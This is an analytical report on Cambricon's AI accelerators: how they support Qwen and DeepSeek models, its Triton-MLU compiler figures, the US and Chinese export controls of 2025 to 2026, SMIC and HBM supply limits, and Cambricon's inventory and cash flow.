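Cambricon has published less about Qwen than about DeepSeek. In its annual report for 2025, Cambricon claimed day-0 support only for DeepSeek-V3.2. It listed Qwen3-Next and Qwen3-VL among the models it was "continuously" adapting, along with Hunyuan from the internet company Tencent and two other Chinese series, LongCat and GLM. That suggests both Qwen models ran on MLUs in some form, but the company gave no dates, card counts or test results for them.

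Qwen3-VL and Qwen3-Next need different work. Qwen3-VL takes images and video as well as text. Qwen3-Next uses linear attention in most of its layers. Linear attention keeps a running summary of fixed size instead of a record for every token. Alibaba kept a similar design in Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, whose weights it released in August 2026. That model uses linear attention in 69 of its 92 layers (vLLM, 2026). The kernels that Cambricon wrote for DeepSeek's indexer are of little use in linear-attention layers, so good support for DeepSeek does not guarantee good support for Qwen.

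With 2.4 trillion parameters, Qwen3.8 is also larger than V4-Pro. The table shows how much memory each model's weights would take per card if they were split evenly across 32 cards.

| Model | Parameters | At 8 bits | At 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 285 billion | 9 GB | 18 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 671 billion | 21 GB | 42 GB |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 50 GB | 100 GB |
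| Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | 2.4 trillion | 75 GB | 150 GB |

There is better public evidence that Qwen3.8 runs on several competitors' chips than on Cambricon's. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, designs accelerators called Zhenwu. *阿里云：真武芯片超节点已成功适配Qwen3.8* (叶, 2026) reported that by July 23 Alibaba was offering Qwen3.8 to cloud customers on a "supernode", a large group of Zhenwu chips with fast links between them. FlagOS, an open-source project for running models on different makers' chips, then adapted the open-weight version to nine makers' products and checked its accuracy on each. The list in 钛媒体's *阿里巴巴开源Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B，众智FlagOS社区同步完成多芯片适配* includes Huawei, Moore Threads, MetaX, Hygon and Kunlunxin, but not Cambricon, even though Machine Heart had described close cooperation between Cambricon and FlagOS in April. Cambricon's absence from the list does not show that Qwen3.8 fails to run on MLUs,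 because Cambricon may have ported the model through vLLM-MLU instead.

No Cambricon announcement of support for Qwen4 has been found as of December 5, 2026, though there has been little time for one. Alibaba launched the flagship Qwen4-Max on November 16, but the first open-weight model of the series, Qwen4-35B-A3B, came out on December 4, according to 智东西's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026). It has 35 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active, and its weights would take 35 GB at 8 bits. Alibaba's Qwen team released it under the Apache 2.0 license, which lets Cambricon adapt it without asking permission. Alibaba was already serving the model on Zhenwu chips on December 4, according to 东方财富网's *阿里开源 Qwen4-35B-A3B 平头哥真武芯片提供大规模推理服务* (2026).

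Cambricon was still making such announcements on November 17, when it announced day-0 support for SenseNova Loop-9B, a small model from the Chinese company SenseTime, according to 每日经济新闻's *寒武纪完成商汤SenseNova Loop-9B适配* (2026). The more likely obstacle with Qwen is that Alibaba has its own chips to promote and less reason than DeepSeek to give Cambricon an early copy.

### Inference, training and production use

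Cambricon's chairman, Chen Tianshi, said at a results briefing in August 2026 that the company had finished adapting five families of Chinese models for inference: GLM, DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax. For training, it was still adapting and optimizing DeepSeek, Qwen and Hunyuan, according to 快科技's *第六代AI处理器研发中！寒武纪官宣：已完成五大国产大模型适配* (2026).

For inference, Chen was claiming that the models run. His statement as reported has no version numbers, and Qwen models range from a few billion parameters to 2.4 trillion, so it is uncertain whether he was including Qwen3.8, which Alibaba had released as an open-weight model only days earlier.

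Training a model requires more of a chip and its software than running one. Developers need additional kernels to calculate how each parameter should change, and small numerical errors can build up over weeks. In its 2025 annual report, Cambricon said it had completed training on several types of models and verified the results, with much higher speed and no loss of accuracy. It also described faster communication for large mixture-of-experts models and better tools for finding faults on clusters, but it didn't name the models or give cluster sizes or speeds. Its claim is compatible with Chen's if the completed runs were small or consisted of further training on finished models. Neither claim shows that anyone has trained a model of DeepSeek's size from scratch on MLUs.

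Cambricon wrote in the same annual report that telecom operators, financial firms and internet companies had deployed its products at scale. It did not name any company that serves DeepSeek or Qwen on them in production, or report how many requests those products handle. DeepSeek itself is not an obvious candidate. In October 2026, it released DeepInfer, the software behind its own large-scale services, with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026).

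### Triton-MLU and the October 2026 speed figures

In October, Cambricon also gave some of its few software speed figures. They were for Triton-MLU, its compiler that turns Triton programs into MLU code. 中财网's *寒武纪Triton-MLU突破 国模国芯协同加速落地* (2026), an investor news item, reported an 18.4-fold speed-up for softmax. Matrix multiplication ran at 1.03 times the speed of a PyTorch baseline on average and 4.5 times at most.

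Softmax turns attention scores into weights that add up to 1. 中财网 does not state what the 18.4-fold gain was measured against. If the baseline was a simple version that goes through memory several times, a fused kernel could easily be many times faster. The effect on a whole model would be much smaller. If softmax took 5% of the running time, making it 18.4 times faster would speed up the model by about 5%.

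The figure for matrix multiplication is more informative, because that operation accounts for most of a language model's arithmetic. The baseline was probably PyTorch on the same MLU, which would normally call Cambricon's own math library. If so, Triton code now performs about as well, on average, as the company's hand-tuned routines. That would be an advance for the two-step method, since engineers could rewrite fewer Triton kernels in BANG C.

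The average may hide some slow cases. If Cambricon tested ten matrix sizes and one ran 4.5 times as fast, the other nine would have to average 0.64 times the baseline speed to give an overall average of 1.03. With a hundred sizes, the other ninety-nine would average almost exactly 1. 中财网 gives neither the number of sizes nor the chip. It also does not compare the results with Nvidia or report any for a complete model, so its figures cannot show how fast DeepSeek or Qwen runs for a user.

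## Export controls, chip supply and the limits of co-design, 2025 to 2026

Cambricon needs another company to manufacture its chips, however good its software is. US rules limit which manufacturers and memory suppliers can work for it. They also limit which Nvidia chips its customers can buy instead, and Beijing has added its own restrictions.

### The rules as of December 2026

Cambricon and some of its subsidiaries are on the US Entity List, so suppliers need a US license to sell them anything covered by US export rules, including many goods made abroad with American technology. Cambricon warned in its prospectus that the listing put its supply chain at risk, including providers of design software, licensed circuit designs, wafers and packaging, some of them hard to replace. The company cannot use TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of Nvidia's chips. It relies instead on SMIC, a Chinese contract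 manufacturer, according to 数独社's *寒武纪，把家底押给2027* (2026). US rules also restrict sales to China of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor in most large AI accelerators.

In September 2025, the US Commerce Department issued a rule extending Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on the list. It then suspended the rule until November 9, 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). That date has passed, and it is unclear whether the department has extended the suspension. If it has not, the rule would also cover Cambricon subsidiaries that are not on the list.

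Cambricon's customers face different rules, which changed several times in 2026. In January, the United States began to consider license applications for Nvidia's H200, a chip from the generation before Blackwell, one by one. The Federal Register (2026) sets out several conditions:

- Shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of those to customers in the United States.
- The buyer must screen remote users to keep out unauthorized ones.
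- An independent laboratory must check every shipment before it leaves the United States.

Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Washington approved ten Chinese buyers of Nvidia's AI chips, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. But Beijing let in few of the chips. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Beijing was issuing import licenses case by case in August. Each company's US allowance was thought to be up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. By November, Reuters reported, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while about 600,000 were in storage in Hong Kong.

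On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had stopped shipping H200 chips to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth there in the quarter that ended on October 25. Kress did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent. Chinese companies therefore have no dependable way to buy H200s, and the US still bans sales of the more advanced Blackwell chips.

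Some Chinese firms have rented Nvidia chips in other countries instead. The Commerce Department's export control bureau addressed this in guidance issued on May 31, 2026. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, exporters need a license to supply advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever it operates. Data centers that already had such chips could keep using them.

Another rule followed on November 16. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) reports that overseas data centers serving Chinese companies must now identify their end users. Exporters also face additional license requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026) describes the rule more strongly, as a ban on advanced US chips in foreign data centers that serve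 Chinese customers. Under either description, the rule gives Chinese firms more reason to want domestic chips.

### Three effects of co-design

Co-design means shaping a model and the chips that run it to suit each other. It could offset export controls by letting a model run on more kinds of chip, increasing each chip's output, or letting developers move training to Chinese chips.

There is good evidence that models now run on more kinds of chip. DeepSeek's V4 ran on chips from several Chinese makers, including Cambricon, on the day of its release. The chipmakers' engineers also deserve much of the credit for this. Operators can therefore use whichever accelerators they can buy, although this does not increase the total supply.

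Changes to a model's design or better kernels can raise output per chip. DeepSeek's sparse attention reduces the work per token on every chip, including Nvidia's, so it helps China manage with fewer chips but gives Chinese chips no advantage over American ones. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) followed V4-Pro on Huawei, Nvidia and AMD chips and reported a 100-fold improvement in 26 days. A gain that large on the same model must have come mostly from software. Speed on release day is therefore a poor guide to what a chip can eventually do, and this applies to Cambricon's launch-day claims too.

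The most detailed figures for a Chinese chip in daily use come from DeepSeek's own service, which runs V4.1 Flash on Huawei's Ascend 950. In a two-hour sample published on December 1, the service generated about 138 tokens per second for each stream of text, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). In early 2025, Bao reported 10 tokens per second for the full DeepSeek model on leading Chinese chips. Both the model and the chip have changed since then, so the difference does not measure the effect of co-design alone.

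Requests in the sample averaged 98,000 input tokens, and the median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds. The servers had already processed and cached most of the input. Without the cache, responding that quickly would have required processing about 350,000 tokens per second for a single request. TechNode does not report the number of chips or simultaneous users, so output per chip cannot be calculated.

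There is much less evidence that training is moving to Chinese chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) summarizes a Chinese newspaper report, based on unnamed industry sources, that DeepSeek plans to train its next model on Ascend. Until now, DeepSeek has used Ascend mainly for inference. Technopolis News reported that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Grace Blackwell chips, possibly in data centers outside China, but it did not describe those signs, so the claim needs caution. If the claim is right, the November rule on remote access threatens the training of Chinese models more than their everyday use.

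### DeepSeek's work for Huawei and for Cambricon

DeepSeek has done far more in public for Huawei's chips than for Cambricon's.

| | Huawei Ascend | Cambricon MLU |
|---|---|---|
| Ran V4 on release day | Yes | Yes |
| Kernels written by DeepSeek for the chip | Yes, September 2026 | None known |
| Support in DeepInfer, DeepSeek's serving software | Yes, October 2026 | None known |
| DeepSeek's own production traffic | V4.1 Flash | None known |
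| Training of a DeepSeek model | Reported plan for V5 | None known |

Cambricon can still benefit from some of this work. DeepInfer's license allows anyone to adapt it, and parts such as request scheduling depend little on the chip. TechNode reported that DeepSeek plans to add code for future models. But Cambricon would have to write the MLU kernels itself, as it did for V3.2-Exp and V4. DeepSeek may also have helped Cambricon privately, but there is no public record of help comparable to its work on Ascend.

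China AI Dispatch's newsletter *The Co-Design* argued in July 2026 that DeepSeek had built V4 for Huawei's Ascend chip rather than porting it. DeepSeek may well have had Ascend in mind, but V4 does not depend on it, since the model also runs on Nvidia's chips and those of other Chinese makers. AI Proem's *Part 2* more cautiously described V4 on Huawei as a reference workload, a shared task for testing and improving China's chips and software. It warned that this did not prove that Huawei could replace Nvidia for training the most advanced models, or that Huawei's programming platform, CANN, had matched Nvidia's CUDA.

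Supply probably helps explain DeepSeek's choice. Industry estimates cited by 数独社 put Huawei's share of SMIC's advanced AI chip capacity in 2026 at about 43% and Cambricon's at about 11%. A faster kernel for Ascend would therefore run on roughly four times as many new chips as one for MLUs.

### Cambricon's next chip

According to its 2025 annual report, Cambricon raised 3.985 billion yuan in October 2025 by selling new shares, mainly to fund the large-model chips and software planned in its prospectus. This was about 3.4 times what the company spent on research in 2025, but a fifth less than the maximum it had planned to raise.

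Cambricon was also developing a new processor architecture and instruction set for training and running language, image and video models. This is probably the sixth-generation processor that 快科技 said was still in development in August 2026. An instruction set defines the operations a chip can perform directly, so Cambricon could use the redesign to add features DeepSeek had asked chipmakers for, such as matrix units that apply scale factors internally. There is no public sign that DeepSeek or Alibaba has advised on the design, and no release date has been found.

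### Chip output, yield and memory

Cambricon does not disclose how many AI chips it sells. At a briefing in October 2026, investors asked about a rumor that it would ship more than a million chips in 2027. *明年芯片出货超100万颗？* (可, 2026) reported that Cambricon's chairman, Chen Tianshi, said the company had never communicated such a figure, and that he gave no volumes for the 690.

The estimates cited by 数独社 come from unnamed industry researchers and cover AI chips made with N+2, SMIC's 7-nanometer-class process, in 2026:

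- SMIC's capacity: about 2.6 million chips
- Chinese demand: about 4.2 million
- shortfall: 1.6 million, or 38% of demand
- Cambricon's share: 11% of 2.6 million, or about 286,000 chips

These numbers are rough at best. According to the same article, Cambricon needs 30,000 wafers a month from a SMIC plant in northern China. Even with only 12 working chips per wafer, that would be 4.3 million chips a year, more than the article's figure for national demand.

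Neither SMIC nor Cambricon publishes its yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that the yield for the 590 and 690 was about 20%, and that Cambricon aimed to deliver 500,000 accelerators in 2026, including up to 300,000 590s and 690s. If that yield is right, raising it to 40% would double output from the same number of wafers.

Memory may be a tighter limit than wafers. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) called high-bandwidth memory (HBM) the bottleneck for Chinese AI chips. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, expected the Chinese memory maker CXMT to produce 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, according to The Decoder. That would be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, which need about seven or eight stacks each. Spread over 2.6 million chips, CXMT's output would provide less than one stack per chip.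 Chipmakers would have to draw on stocks of foreign memory, find other suppliers or use slower memory.

CXMT began trial production of HBM3e, a newer type of high-bandwidth memory, in 2026. Cambricon is among the companies testing it with their own processors, 数独社 reported, and commercial products could include it in 2027 at the earliest.

### What Cambricon's accounts show

Cambricon's revenue rose from 1.17 billion yuan in 2024 to 6.5 billion in 2025. Revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was 9.53 billion yuan, according to 中国证券报's *国产AI芯片龙头，业绩同比增长147%，存货超百亿元* (2026).

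Inventory grew even faster than sales, from 4.94 billion yuan at the end of 2025 to 11.67 billion at the end of September 2026. The breakdown for June points to a supply problem rather than unsold products. Of 8.25 billion yuan in inventory, 5.28 billion was raw materials and 2.42 billion was work in progress at outside manufacturers. Finished goods were worth only 85 million yuan, down from 353 million at the start of the year, so Cambricon seems to have been selling chips about as fast as it could complete them. Reported price rises also suggest scarcity. 数独社 cites a Reuters report that provisional quotes for the 690 had risen by 20 to 30% in two months, though Cambricon replied that it had not announced a price increase.

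At Cambricon's third-quarter gross margin of 59%, inventory that cost 11.67 billion yuan would sell for about 28 billion, roughly twice the company's 2026 revenue target of 13.5 billion. Either Cambricon is preparing for much higher sales in 2027 or it has bought too much.

Some evidence supports the less favorable reading. Cambricon wrote down its inventory by 502 million yuan in nine months, mainly because raw materials were aging. Advance payments from customers stood at only 141 million yuan in September, so customers carry little of the risk. Chen said the company buys based on both orders and forecasts, but he did not say how much of the inventory already had a buyer.

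Cambricon is also using credit from its suppliers to pay for its inventory build-up, and owed them 6.8 billion yuan in September. Operations brought in only 228 million yuan of cash in the first nine months of the year, against a profit of 3.7 billion, according to 凤凰网财经's *寒武纪前三季度净利37.15亿元，经营现金流仅2.28亿元，存货116.65亿元激增136%* (2026). 山西证券, a Chinese broker, sees the advance purchases as a way to secure capacity while memory is scarce. That is reasonable if the memory arrives on time, but a delay would leave Cambricon with unfinished chips and large bills.

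### Do the controls hold China back?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, has long argued that the United States should sell chips to China. In April 2026 he said that giving up that market is "a disservice to our country". Supporters of chip sales often argue that export controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency, because companies that can't buy from Nvidia buy from Huawei and Cambricon, which then have more money for new designs and more users to find faults in their software. Cambricon's growth and DeepSeek's work on Ascend both fit this argument. Cambricon's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was 13 times its revenue in all of 2023.

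But Beijing is also protecting its chipmakers. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on superior Nvidia hardware. It held back most H200s even after Washington had approved them. Supporters of Huang's position can answer that Beijing became unwilling to depend on Nvidia because of earlier US controls. That is plausible, but Cambricon's sales cannot show whether it is true, because both governments were pushing customers toward Chinese chips.

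Others argue that the controls work because China still has too few chips. DeepSeek said that higher throughput for V4 would have to wait for shipments of Ascend chips, and MiniMax, another Chinese model developer, said in December 2026 that computing power was scarce. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest for AI, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones are less energy-efficient.

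To match Colossus 2, Horinger would need about 14 times as much output from each unit of computing capacity. Co-design is unlikely to close a gap that large. Better kernels can help a great deal when the first version is slow, but Nvidia's users improve theirs too. DeepSeek also publishes many of its methods, so American companies can adopt them.

The shortage is partly Beijing's choice, though, because it could let into the mainland the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, about twice the number of chips SMIC is estimated to make for Cambricon in 2026. Comparing the largest sites also exaggerates the problem for inference, which operators can spread over many smaller data centers. Training a very large model is harder to divide that way.

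For now, the stronger argument is that supply still limits China. US controls and Beijing's import limits have helped create demand for Cambricon's chips, but SMIC and CXMT cannot yet meet it. CXMT's HBM3e could ease the shortage from 2027. SemiAnalysis has recommended that the United States add CXMT to its sanctions list.
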